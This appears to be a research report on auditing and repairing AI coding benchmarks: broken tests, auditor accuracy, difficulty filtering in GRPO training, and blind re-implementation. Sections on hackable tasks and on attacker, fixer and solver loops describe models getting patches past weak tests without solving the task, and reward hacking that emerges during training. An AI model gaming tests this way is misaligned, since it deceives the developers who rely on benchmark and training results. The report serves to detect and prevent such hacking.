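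Lue Chee Lip and colleagues measured the effort a task takes by counting the tokens in its shortest successful attempt. The median was 24,829 tokens for tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,388 for tasks they passed more often. The measure depends on how wordy each model is, and it can't be calculated for a task that no agent has passed.

### How models pass broken tasks

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken seems to conflict with the benchmark's scores. If the graders for 30% of the tasks rejected every solution, no score could exceed 70%. But OpenAI reports that the best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 of the 731 tasks, by the time of the audit.

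The best model must therefore have passed some of the broken tasks. The table gives the smallest possible number based on each of OpenAI's two reviews, assuming the model passed every sound task.

| | Agent review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Highest score if every broken task rejected all work | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks the best model must have passed | At least 56 | At least 105 |
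| Broken tasks whose main fault is low test coverage | About 30 | About 69 |
| Other broken tasks the best model must have passed | At least 26 | At least 36 |

An incomplete solution can pass a task with low test coverage, so the model's passes on those tasks are easy to explain. But even if it passed all of them, it must also have passed at least 26 or 36 tasks with faults that usually cause the grader to reject correct work.

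It could do so because an unfair test usually rejects only some correct solutions, just as the sorting task's second test rejects only sorts done in place. A model may also guess an unstated requirement, or remember or copy the original fix. A broken task can therefore have almost any pass rate.

Removing the tasks that no model solves leaves many broken tasks in place. Zhang and colleagues built a set of 512 SWE-Gym tasks that a small model had solved in some but not all of eight attempts. By their audit, 97 of these tasks (19%) had a test that rejects correct work.

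### Why difficulty matters for training

A model also learns little from tasks that are far too hard or too easy for it. In a common training method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward *rᵢ* with the rest of the group:

advantage of attempt *i* = (*rᵢ* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

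Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all the attempts in a group pass or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, the variance of the reward is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's pass rate on the task. If the eight attempts in a group are independent, the probability that they all get the same reward is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸.

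| Pass rate *p* | Variance *p*(1 − *p*) | Groups of eight with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 66% |
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 66% |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |

At a pass rate of 0.05, when all eight attempts in a group get the same result, that result is almost always failure. Larger groups help only partly. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that in one collection of mathematics problems, 44% give no signal with eight attempts and 17% still give none with 64.

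Developers can avoid wasting updates on such tasks by filtering them out during training. In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each mathematics problem 16 times. They kept a problem only if its pass rate fell within a chosen range, and drew more problems until the training batch was full. Because they measured the pass rate with the current model, the selection changed as the model improved.

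They trained a three-billion-parameter model and averaged its scores on five mathematics benchmarks. It scored 26.3% without filtering and 30.1% when they kept only problems with pass rates between 30% and 70%. Removing only the easy problems or only the hard ones gave lower scores than no filter. The 30–70% filter also raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 39.6% to 41.8%. The narrowest filter, from 40% to 60%, overtook ordinary training in fewer than half as many updates, but a filter that strict can make training slower overall because the model needs many more attempts to fill each batch.

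Bae and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for intermediate difficulty. They derive *p*(1 − *p*)/(2β²) as a lower bound on the distance between the starting model and the best model training could reach, where *p* is the pass rate and β controls how strongly training discourages change. The expression is better read as an approximation, because at *p* = 0.5 and β = 1 it gives 0.125, while their exact formula gives about 0.120. When β is small, the exact distance is greatest at a pass rate well below 50%. The theory still supports avoiding pass rates of 0 and 1, but the case for the middle of the range depends mostly on the experiments, which covered only mathematics and fairly small models.

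Models solve many coding tasks either every time or never. In the screening for *LEGO-RL* (2026), a model never solved 72.7% of the tasks and always solved 13.4%. The developers kept the tasks that it solved one, two or three times in four attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports a similar pattern and also drops tasks of both kinds.

A lack of signal does not fully explain why models learn slowly from hard tasks. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 hard prompts through five training runs with groups of eight. On average, these prompts contributed to 2.14 updates per run, compared with 5.26 for easy prompts, but every one contributed at least once. About a fifth contributed as often as the average prompt that the model learned well, yet the model still improved slowly on them.

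Difficulty filters also don't replace an audit. They discard a broken task even if one added sentence would have made it useful, and they keep a hackable task if its pass rate falls within the chosen range. A single pass in a group of eight attempts receives an advantage of about 2.6, whether it was legitimate or a hack. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) found that early hacking emerged 2.4 times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones.

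Some developers therefore check quality and difficulty separately. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) defines a high-quality task as one with no noise in its rewards, and treats difficulty as relative to the model being trained. *ProgAgent* filters tasks by pass rate only after its independent solver has checked them. The filter removed 35 of 250 tasks because a model had solved them either never or at least 80% of the time at one or more problem sizes.

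### Can unusual pass rates confirm an audit?

If an auditor has correctly identified hackable tasks, models might pass those tasks unusually often for their difficulty. Rajan tested this with the results of 134 public SWE-bench submissions. He compared the 28 tasks that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had hacked in one run with the other 21 in his sample, within groups of tasks that people had rated equally difficult.

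The submissions passed the hackable tasks 28.6 percentage points more often, and 130 of the 134 showed a gap in this direction. Rajan then drew 2,000 random sets of tasks with the same mix of difficulty ratings and reference-patch sizes, and at most one produced a gap as large. The agreement among submissions is less informative, because they all attempted the same 49 tasks.

Most of the gap has a simpler explanation than hacking. An auditor can count a task as hackable only if the attacker gets a patch past the tests. Tasks that almost nothing can pass, whether they are very hard or their tests are unfair, end up in the comparison group and lower its pass rate. Sonnet 5.5 passed 32 of the 49 tasks with some patch, correct or not, and those 32 included all 28 hackable tasks. Comparing them with the other 17 gives a gap of 27.1 points, almost as large as the original one.

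Rajan therefore drew new random sets that also matched the hackable tasks on whether the attacker had passed them. About 9% of these sets had a gap at least as large as the observed one, so the result could easily be due to chance. Combining three runs of the attacker gave a clearer result. The 29 tasks it hacked in at least two runs had a gap of 30.9 points, which only 1.4% of matched random sets reached. Weak tests may raise pass rates somewhat, but by much less than the original gap suggests.

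An inaccurate audit can also appear to pass this check. The 14 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4 passed in Rajan's audit had a gap of 14.1 points. Removing the three it passed only with the real fix made the list more accurate but reduced the gap to 7.6 points.

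## How much can an audit verdict be trusted?

An audit verdict contains two separate judgments, the severity of the fault and the auditor's confidence that it exists. In the sorting task, a mistyped expected result of `[1, 3, 2]` is very severe because every correct sort fails, and one run of the reference solution confirms the fault. If an auditor who has only read the files suspects that the container has no working copy of Python, that fault would be just as severe, but the auditor can't be confident of it until someone starts the container.

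### How audits record severity and confidence

Auto Benchmark Audit, Wang and colleagues' tool for auditing many kinds of benchmark, rates severity from 0 to 2. The auditing model assesses whether most of five hypothetical developers with experience in the field, given only the instruction, could reliably write a solution that passes the tests.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 (no issue) | The instruction is sufficient and the tests are fair, even if the task is very hard |
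| 1 (minor) | A competent developer can work out what the tests want, but only with deliberate effort, and some would choose another reasonable reading and fail |
| 2 (major) | Expertise cannot make up for what the instruction omits or gets wrong, or the tests are too narrow, too broad or aimed at something else |

A minor issue can therefore still make correct work fail. Wang and colleagues also describe a major issue as one that makes a task unsolvable, but tests that are too broad let incorrect work pass, so the 2 rating covers both false rejections and false passes. The tool has no confidence scale, but each finding cites the files behind it so that a person can check them.

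BenchGuard, the auditing tool from *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), records severity and confidence separately. Severity has four levels, from "low" for an edge case to "critical" for a task that nobody can complete. For confidence, the auditing model estimates the probability that its own finding is real. BenchGuard labels a finding "confirmed" at 0.8 or above, "likely" from 0.55 and "possible" from 0.3, and discards anything lower. "Confirmed" is misleading, because at that point nobody has reviewed the model's finding. Tu and colleagues warn that the estimates are not calibrated, so findings rated 0.8 may not be right 80% of the time.

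Human reviewers tend to record confidence in words. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 review, engineers wrote whether each claim held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the relevant line. Dan and colleagues report that the engineers left 45 of the 200 flagged tasks unchanged because the flag did not hold. More than half of those rejected flags claimed that the instruction gave away the solution.

### Five kinds of evidence

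The steps an auditor took to reach a verdict are a better guide to its reliability than a model's own confidence. The table lists five kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|
| One model reads the task | The model may have misread it |
| Several readings agree | The readers may share a mistake |
| People review the task independently | They may disagree about what the instruction implies, or miss a fault that appears only when the code runs |
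| Someone demonstrates the fault by running code | The run shows what the verifier did, but a person or model must still judge whether the work was correct |
| The benchmark's maintainers adopt a fix | They may have fixed something harmless, and many real faults never get a fix |

This ordering is a synthesis, and no published audit uses all of it. It draws on the evidence hierarchy that Wang and colleagues used to validate Auto Benchmark Audit. They ranked "fixes in the wild" highest, meaning cases where practitioners repaired or abandoned a benchmark without having seen the audit. Those practitioners had a stake in being right and weren't trying to evaluate an auditing tool. Lists of known faults that researchers compiled to test auditors come next, along with Wang and colleagues' own manual review.

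The order is a rule of thumb. Running a test can show whether it rejects an in-place sort, but deciding whether the instruction allows one means reading the instruction, and the judgment of five careful readers is better evidence on that than any number of test runs.

### Auto Benchmark Audit: one model's reading at scale

Auto Benchmark Audit uses two agents. The first downloads a benchmark and records the location of each task's instruction, tests and reference solution. The second reads those files and writes its findings, each with a category, severity rating, evidence and suggested fix. In the main audit, the second agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 at an average cost of about $0.60 per task.

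Wang and colleagues ran the audit on 168 benchmarks. Some had been cited in at least two of five recent model releases, and the rest came from NeurIPS 2025 papers. The audit covered 34,285 tasks in total, often using a sample of 200 from a larger benchmark. It found a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The rate of major issues was 13.2% in mathematics and 14.1% in coding, but above 40% in medicine and in safety, where grading often depends on rubrics or LLM judges.

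All of these figures come from static mode, in which the auditor reads only the task's files. In trajectory mode, it also reads recorded attempts and test output. Wang and colleagues compared the modes on eight benchmarks, and trajectory mode flagged 8.5% more tasks as having a major issue. On average, static mode gave a major rating to only 53% of the major issues that trajectory mode found. Wang and colleagues treat this overlap as support for static mode, but static mode missed or underrated nearly half of those issues.

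An auditor who reads an agent's attempts may wrongly blame the task when the agent fails. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that trajectory mode also flagged many tasks the agent had passed.

An auditor's precision is the share of its findings that are right, and its recall is the share of real faults it finds. To measure precision, Wang and colleagues had people review a sample of findings. Their strict precision figure counts only findings that identify the actual problem, while their partial figure also counts those that are partly right.

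| Findings reviewed | Mode | Number | Strict precision | Partial precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, from 12 well-known benchmarks | Static | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, from the same benchmarks | Static | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, from SWE-bench Verified | Trajectory | 25 | 92% | 96% |

The samples are small. With 56 findings, the 95% confidence interval around 73% runs from about 60% to 83%.

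To measure recall, Wang and colleagues used fixes that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed independently. They excluded changes that would not affect an agent, such as extra memory, which left 21 separate issues. In trajectory mode, the auditor found 14 of them (66.7%) under the strict standard and 17 (81.0%) when partial matches were counted. One of the four it missed entirely was a set of leftover files that let an agent cheat on a task about repairing a git project.

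The auditor also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers' fixes didn't touch. Wang and colleagues reviewed 11 findings on seven of these tasks and judged eight correct. The 58.3% precision measured only against the maintainers' list is too low because the list omitted some real faults.

### What 73% precision does to the 25.7% figure

If only 73% of the flagged tasks have a major issue, the share falls from 25.7% to about 18.8% (0.73 × 25.7%). With the partial figure of 91%, it falls to 23.4%. Both results depend on assumptions that the data do not fully support.

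One assumption behind the 18.8% estimate is that precision is the same for tasks as for findings. The reviewers judged findings, and the audit made 14,024 major findings on only 8,819 tasks. A task with two findings still has a major issue if only one of them is wrong. If 27% of the findings are wrong, that makes about 3,790 wrong findings. In the worst case, each is the only finding on its task, and the share of tasks with a real issue drops to about 15%. In the best case, every flagged task has at least one correct finding, and the share stays at 25.7%. The 18.8% estimate lies between these limits, but the true share could be higher or lower.

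The calculation also assumes that the 12 reviewed benchmarks represent all 168. None of the 12 are from the medical or safety groups, which account for 38% of the tasks with major issues. Reviewers might find more or fewer false alarms there.

Multiplying by precision corrects for false alarms but not for faults the audit missed. If the auditor had found two-thirds of the faulty tasks, as it did with the issues in Terminal-Bench 2, the corrected share would be 18.8% ÷ 0.667, or about 28%. That recall figure comes from a trajectory-mode audit of one benchmark by an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, so it may be too high for the static audit.

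SWE-bench Verified offers a rough check on the static audit, which found major issues in 21 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and only minor ones in another 36. OpenAI's engineers had found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks they reviewed. The two audits used different standards, but the gap suggests that static reading misses many faults in coding tasks. The 25.7% figure is more reliable as evidence that faults are common than as an estimate of their exact share.

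### BenchGuard and repeated readings

BenchGuard works more simply than Auto Benchmark Audit. A model receives the instruction, reference solution, grading script and description of the setting in a single request and compares them. Tu and colleagues used it on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's creators confirmed 12 of the faults it found. In one task, the instruction named a file of heart recordings sampled at 1,000 hertz, but the reference solution read a file sampled at 100 hertz, a mismatch that experts had missed in several rounds of review.

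The second test used BixBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. Experts had independently re-reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. Wang and colleagues later ran Auto Benchmark Audit on the same tasks from both benchmarks. The table compares the tools, each running on Claude Opus 4.6.

| Benchmark | Tool | Strict recall | Partial recall | Partial precision |
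|---|---|---|---|---|
| BixBench (24 known issues) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 62.5% | 79.2% | 71.4% |
| BixBench (24 known issues) | BenchGuard | 54.2% | 79.2% | 67.7% |
| ScienceAgentBench (12 known issues) | Auto Benchmark Audit | 83.3% | 91.7% | 51.9% |
| ScienceAgentBench (12 known issues) | BenchGuard | 83.3% | 91.7% | 58.1% |

The tools perform about equally well. The largest difference in recall, on BixBench, comes from two issues. Recall on ScienceAgentBench is also less informative than it looks. Tu and colleagues compiled the list of known issues from their own auditing, so it can't include faults that BenchGuard missed.

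Repeating an audit with several models raises either recall or confidence, depending on how the auditor combines the results. Tu and colleagues ran five models on the BixBench tasks. At least one model exactly identified 20 of the 24 issues, but people would have to sort through 383 findings to get to them. At least three models agreed on only 11 of the 24. An auditor who acted only on majority findings would have fewer false alarms but miss more than half of the real issues.

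Experts and models also missed different things. In one BixBench task, the reference solution dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned. All five models noticed this, but the experts' revision didn't address it, so a finding that disagrees with an expert revision isn't necessarily wrong. In another task, the experts added a required number format although the grader already accepted both formats, so an adopted fix doesn't prove that the fault mattered.

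Rajan measured how closely two model reviewers agreed on 169 patches that had passed their tests but behaved differently from the reference solution on an input the issue described. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of the patches wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which did not see those verdicts, agreed on 56 of them and judged another 32 wrong. The two gave the same answer for 79% of the patches, but they would have agreed on about half by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.58. The number of wrong patches is 56 if both reviewers must agree and 92 if either verdict is enough.

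### What five engineers agreed on

Using several human reviewers protects against one reviewer's mistake only if they form their views separately. The five engineers in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro first judged each task without the automatic analysis, but they could then use it as supporting context, so their final labels may not have been independent of it.

OpenAI reports that the engineers' judgments overlapped with 74% of the fault categories the agent review assigned. This figure measures agreement on the type of fault, so two reviewers can agree that the OpenLibrary task is broken but still differ on the category, with one calling the instruction misleading and the other calling the test too strict. The engineers also assigned several labels to the same task more often than the agents did, which makes some overlap more likely.

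The engineers seem to have agreed more on whether a task was broken at all. "Not broken" was never their most common label for a flagged task. But OpenAI doesn't report how often the five engineers agreed with one another, and its count of 249 broken tasks depends on how it combined their judgments. A rule that required all five to agree would have produced a lower count.

The agreement figures also don't cover the 445 tasks outside the deeper review. Even if only 5% of those were broken, the number of broken tasks would rise by about 22, or 3% of the benchmark. Auditors can estimate such misses by reviewing a random sample of the tasks they did not flag. Zhang and colleagues did something similar in their SWE-Gym audit, where two people checked 30 assertions from tasks the audit had kept.

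### Running an LLM judge's verdicts

Some verdicts can be checked by running code. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known exploits, and an LLM judge read each test and decided whether it would work. The reference solution must pass a working test and the exploit must fail it, so Rajan ran every judged test on both.

In the sorting task, a test with the list `[2, 2, 1]` and the expected result `[1, 2, 2]` would block the function that drops repeated numbers. If the model had written `[1, 2]` as the expected result, the reference solution would fail. If the model had used the list `[4, 3]`, both programs would pass. A judge who reads quickly could approve all three tests.

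Over four runs, the judge approved 92 tests.

| Result when Rajan ran the test | Approved tests |
|---|---|
| The reference solution passes and the exploit fails, so the judge was right | 31 |
| The reference solution fails | 14 |
| Both pass | 16 |
| The run could not decide | 31 |

The judge was right about 31 of the 61 tests that the runs could settle, or 51%. The remaining 31 tests were undecidable, mostly because Rajan could not insert the test into the project or apply the exploit to the code. The judge's precision across all 92 tests could be from 34% to 67%, depending on how many of the undecidable ones it got right.

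In three of the four runs, Rajan first discarded tests that failed on the reference solution. The judge then did better, getting 26 of 42 decidable verdicts right. Having the judge vote three times did not clearly help. In the run with a single reading, it got 9 of 11 decidable verdicts right, but that is too few verdicts to show that one reading is better.

These errors strongly affected the study's conclusion. In the run without that filter, the judge marked seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but execution confirmed only one. The study used older models, including Claude Sonnet 4 to write the tests, and newer ones may assess tests more accurately.

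Rajan relied on such verdicts in the first version of the paper and claimed to have repaired 9 of 11 tasks. Three of the 11 needed no repair, because the attacker had passed them only with the real fix. Counting those three as hackable also inflated the reported share of hackable tasks to 28.6%.

The checks also exposed two errors in Rajan's own software. A later run had replaced a results file, but the repair program still looked up exploits by their old positions in it, so 19 of the 20 exploits it tried to block were not the ones Rajan had verified. Another program applied only the parts of a patch that fitted the code, then ran the tests anyway. Neither error produced a warning. An auditor can therefore trust an executed check only after confirming that the intended code ran.

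### Proving that a task is broken

A demonstration shows what happens to one solution. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) try to prove the stronger claim that no program can satisfy both the instruction and the tests. They call such a task conflicted. Their system uses Lean, a programming language with a small, trusted program, called the kernel, that can check mathematical proofs.

SpecGuard works in three steps:

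1. One agent reads the instruction and the project's code, with the tests hidden, and writes a precise specification of the required behaviour in Lean.
2. A second agent translates the tests into Lean without correcting or judging them.
3. A third agent connects the translations, and the kernel checks whether the specification fails any test.

The result is a proof that no program *f* satisfies both Spec(*f*) and Test(*f*). In the impossible version of the sorting task, the specification would require `[3, 1, 2]` to become `[1, 2, 3]`, the test would require `[3, 2, 1]`, and the kernel would confirm the conflict by simple calculation. The difficult part is translating the task's specification and test into the formal statements Spec(*f*) and Test(*f*).

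A certificate like this covers only one kind of fault. The sorting task's original second test is unfair because it rejects an in-place sort, but it doesn't create a conflict, because a function that returns a new list satisfies both the instruction and the test. SpecGuard also doesn't look for loopholes, and finding no conflict doesn't prove that the task is sound or even solvable.

Biyani and Dvijotham tested SpecGuard on 349 SWE-bench tasks whose tests they had changed to contradict the instruction. They compared it with an LLM judge that read each task five times and took a majority vote. The table gives the results with GPT-5.6 Sol.

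| Verdict | SpecGuard | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict, on tasks with a changed test | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflict with a Lean proof | 51.1% | None |
| No conflict, on tasks with a changed test | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| Inconclusive, on tasks with a changed test | 34.9% | 0% |
| Conflict, on the original tasks | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard wrongly cleared far fewer conflicted tasks than the judge did, although the judge detected slightly more of them. SpecGuard's advantage comes from returning "inconclusive" on tasks that the judge labeled sound. SpecGuard's highest detection rate, 72.8%, came from a different model, Claude Fable 5.

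Real benchmarks contain fewer conflicts than this test set, so a larger share of conflict verdicts would be false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 tasks had conflicts, then at the rates in the table SpecGuard would correctly flag about 29 of them and wrongly flag 57 of the other 950. Only a third of its conflict verdicts would be right, compared with about 58% of the judge's. Some of the original SWE-bench tasks may have real conflicts, in which case the true false-alarm rates are lower than those in the table.

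A proof's reliability also depends on the translation from English to Lean, because the kernel can't check whether the Lean specification means the same as the English instruction. If the instruction allows two behaviours and the specification permits only one, Lean may prove a conflict that isn't in the instruction. A manual audit of 60 formalizations behind successful proofs found 52 faithful, 2 weak and 6 spurious, which suggests that about one proof in ten is mathematically correct but isn't reliable evidence about the task.

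Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 cases from GitHub in which a project's tests contradicted its intended behaviour. SpecGuard reported a conflict in nine and gave a proof for eight of them. It was inconclusive on 12 and missed one. Because every case contained a conflict, the trial measures how many SpecGuard finds but not how often it raises false alarms.

### Why the counts for SWE-Bench Pro differ

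Auditors have published very different counts of faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. Much of the difference comes from what they counted and when.

| Share of 731 tasks | Tasks | Source | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 85 | Wang and colleagues | Tasks in which one model found a major issue by reading the files |
| 15–24% | Not given | An individual's audit, described in an online comment | Tasks that the auditor considered unsolvable because of ambiguity or narrow tests |
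| 27% | 200 | OpenAI | Tasks that a researcher judged broken with the help of investigator agents |
| 27% | 200 | Dan and colleagues | Tasks that two later automatic audits flagged, before engineers checked them |
| 34% | 249 | OpenAI | Tasks that the engineers judged broken |
| 53% | 387 | Dan and colleagues | Tasks that an early automatic audit flagged for revision |
| 66% | 480 | Dan and colleagues | Tasks that the companies repaired or removed |

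The 15% to 24% range is the weakest evidence, because the auditor's comment doesn't explain the method. The range also excludes tasks that are too easy to pass. OpenAI's counts include those tasks, and without them its two reviews give 23% and 25%.

The two counts of 200 match by coincidence. OpenAI counted tasks that a person had judged broken in the original benchmark, while Dan and colleagues counted unconfirmed flags, many of which engineers later rejected. Those flags also came from a partly repaired benchmark, because engineers had revised the tasks from the early audit before the later audits began.

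The 53% figure comes from that early audit, which looked for misjudged difficulty, opportunities for reward hacking, and mismatches between instructions and tests, so a flagged task did not always give wrong verdicts. The 66% figure counts the tasks that the maintainers changed, not the tasks that were broken. For 223 of those 480 tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to run fewer irrelevant tests.

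Dan and colleagues' results can be compared more closely with OpenAI's by excluding faults in the verifier or setting and miscellaneous edits. That leaves 212 tasks, or 29% of the benchmark, in which the instruction omitted a requirement, contradicted the tests or gave away the solution, or the tests were inadequate. OpenAI's estimate was about 30%. But the categories don't match exactly, and the two teams may have found different tasks.

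## How are faulty environments repaired, and how is a repair checked?

The developer of the sorting task could deal with its unfair second test by adding a sentence to the instruction requiring the original list to stay unchanged, by deleting the test, or by dropping the task from the benchmark. The first option makes the task more explicit, the second makes it easier to pass, and the third leaves a smaller benchmark. An edit can introduce a new fault, so maintainers have to check the repaired task.

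### From 731 tasks to 642

Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro in three rounds. In the first, they fixed 40 container images, some of which contained leaked test files. In the second, engineers revised the 387 tasks flagged by an early automatic audit and reran the audit on each batch until about 700 of the 731 tasks passed. They could not get the other 30 or so to pass by editing the tasks alone, but all 731 stayed in for the third round.

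In the third round, the artifact audit, which compares instructions with tests, and the failure audit, which reviews failed attempts, together flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three contracted engineers then checked every flag, each working in a programming language they use professionally. The checks took 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task.

Of the 391 repaired tasks in the release, 51 came from the engineers' confirmed flags and 340 from a final review of the whole benchmark. Of those 340 repairs, 116 changed an instruction, 223 changed only grading files, and one added a check to a test. Dan and colleagues discarded 89 other tasks and made no task-specific change to the remaining 251.

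They also fixed faults in the grading code that many tasks share. For projects in the Go language, the old verifier ran every test in the project, and some runs failed because they ran out of time or memory. On 253 tasks, the new verifier runs only the relevant tests. In other cases, Python had kept a compiled copy of the old code, so the verifier tested that copy instead of the agent's fix. The new verifier deletes such copies first. On all 642 tasks in the final set, the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails.

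### Correcting the instruction but not the tests

The engineers could correct a task's instruction, but they could not change a hidden test to match it. If a hidden test checked a behaviour that the reference patch added, the instruction had to state that behaviour without describing how the patch implemented it. If the test was wrong, the engineers discarded the task, because rewriting the instruction to match the test would have meant asking agents for the wrong behaviour.

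In one discarded task from the webclients project, the instruction defined a function that takes an `Element`, a single part of a web page, but the test passed it a whole `Document`. The engineers also discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the reference patch was written, because explaining this in the instruction would have given away the solution.

The vuls task is an example of a repaired instruction. The agent has to list the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test includes an application stored at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` whose name fields cannot be read, and the expected name is "Sample". The original instruction required agents to preserve names exactly as returned, trimming only whitespace, and never mentioned removing the ".app" ending. Some agents reported "Sample.app", others reported the error text as the name, and no attempt passed.

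The new instruction tells agents to use the name of the enclosing folder without its extension, and to leave unreadable fields empty. The test stayed the same. Dan and colleagues then tried five systems, and all of them passed.

Another maintainer might have changed the test to accept "Sample.app", since the original instruction arguably supports that answer. Dan and colleagues reject such edits because weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. Adding a sentence to the instruction also changes the task, although here the sentence only supplied a detail that none of the agents had worked out.

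A repair to the verifier can change the verdict on an existing patch. In a task from flipt, a correct patch has to update a configuration file that the tests also use. The hidden tests included their own changes to that file, and the old verifier could not apply them over the agent's changes. Conflicts like this caused 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail. The new verifier restores the file before applying the tests' changes, so the same patch passes. But after a repair to the instructions, maintainers need new attempts, because the earlier agents were following different instructions.

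### Solving the repaired task blind

An engineer who adds a missing requirement to a task's instruction already knows the answer, so they may not notice if the new wording is still unclear. Dan and colleagues therefore used blind re-implementation, in which a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch wrote a solution from the edited instruction. They included the edit in the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

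In the sorting task, the second engineer would read that the original list must stay unchanged, build a new list and pass both tests. If the instruction still left out that requirement, an engineer who sorted in place would fail and reveal the omission. But an engineer who happened to build a new list would pass anyway, so one success doesn't prove that the instruction is complete.

Blind re-implementation also isn't designed to find loopholes. An engineer trying to sort a list won't write a function that always returns `[1, 2, 3]`. This helps explain why Rajan found 23 hackable tasks in a sample of 100 from a benchmark that had passed so much human checking.

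### SWE-Bench Pro Verified

Another team repaired the same benchmark at about the same time and called its version *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*. According to Dan and colleagues, this team started from public fault reports and outside audits, including OpenAI's, and refined 102 tasks. It checked the changes by having models attempt the tasks. It also hid test files from agents and blocked a list of code-hosting sites, a looser restriction than V2's.

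Starting from reports directs effort to faults that have already caused trouble, but can miss unreported ones. The 102 refined tasks are not directly comparable with V2's 391 repairs, because 223 of V2's repairs changed only grading files. V2 changed 167 instructions.

Model runs are cheaper than engineers' time, and several runs can produce several different solutions. But a model may pass a task with an incomplete instruction because it remembers the original fix, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with Django's `edit_only` parameter. When a model fails, someone still has to determine whether the model or the instruction was at fault. An engineer who re-implements the task without being shown the original fix is less likely to know it, but provides only one solution. Dan and colleagues present this blind re-implementation as an advantage of their benchmark, and report no experiment comparing the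 two methods on the same tasks.

### When to discard a task

Discarding a task is quick and cannot introduce a new fault, but it reduces what the benchmark covers. OpenAI's 2024 screening of SWE-bench removed 68.3% of the tasks it examined. Dan and colleagues kept far more, and whether they kept a task depended heavily on the type of fault.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty verifier or setting | 228 | 19 |
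| Requirement missing from the instruction | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |

Engineers could often easily fix a missing requirement by adding a few words to the instruction. Weak tests led to the most discards because the engineers did not write new tests, apart from adding one check. The discards also include 16 tasks that engineers had repaired but Dan and colleagues removed before release.

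Some of the tasks with weak tests might have been repairable. For each of the 23 tasks that Rajan hacked in V2, a model-written test now accepts the reference solution and rejects the hack. But a test that blocks one hack may miss others, and may reject correct solutions that differ from the reference.

Some tasks can't be fixed by adding tests. Zhong and colleagues describe a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent must destroy a file by overwriting it several times with `shred`. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so the verifier can't determine whether the agent followed the instruction. A maintainer would have to redesign the setting or discard the task.

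### Running the tests that models write

Rajan ran model-written tests on the reference solutions for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed. Adding any of these 65 tests to the verifier would have made it reject the reference solution. Rajan examined six faulty tests that an LLM judge had approved and found a bug in each, such as a wrong import path or a check that reversed the function's documented behaviour.

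Discarding these faulty tests did not make the judge's claims reliable. Execution confirmed two of the five repairs the judge claimed with this step, compared with only one of seven without it. The mix-up of exploits in Rajan's software partly explains the two-of-five result.

Models can still write useful tests if a program runs every test and discards the bad ones. In a later audit, Rajan looked for tests to block 324 wrong patches that had passed in a public set of training attempts. For 290 of them, a model produced a test that the reference solution passed and the wrong patch failed. This result counts patches with at least one working test, so it can't be compared directly with the 61.9% failure rate for individual tests.

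### Attackers, fixers and solvers

A program can automate the whole cycle of finding and closing loopholes. Zhong and colleagues' system repeats three steps, each carried out by a different agent:

1. An attacker looks for a way to pass without doing the task.
2. A fixer edits a copy of the verifier to reject the successful attack. If it judges that the attacker actually solved the task, it changes nothing.
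3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the system keeps the edit. If it fails, the system reverses the edit and gives the fixer a record of the failure.

Without a solver, a fixer could stop every attack by making the verifier reject all work. Zhong and colleagues saw something close to this on KernelBench, where they saved money by replaying the reference solution instead of using a solver. They tested the shared verifier on one task. The repair cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success from 76% to 0% without hints, and from 62% to 0% with descriptions of published exploits, but the repaired verifier also rejected every honest attempt.

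The fixer had blocked `load_inline`, the standard way to submit custom GPU code. The reference solution doesn't use it, so replaying that solution didn't reveal the problem. Zhong and colleagues then showed the fixer some rejected honest attempts and had it relax two restrictions. Honest pass rates returned to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Claude Opus 4.7, while the attacks still failed. The paper's claim that hardening preserved honest solutions on KernelBench therefore depends on a correction made after the main process had finished.

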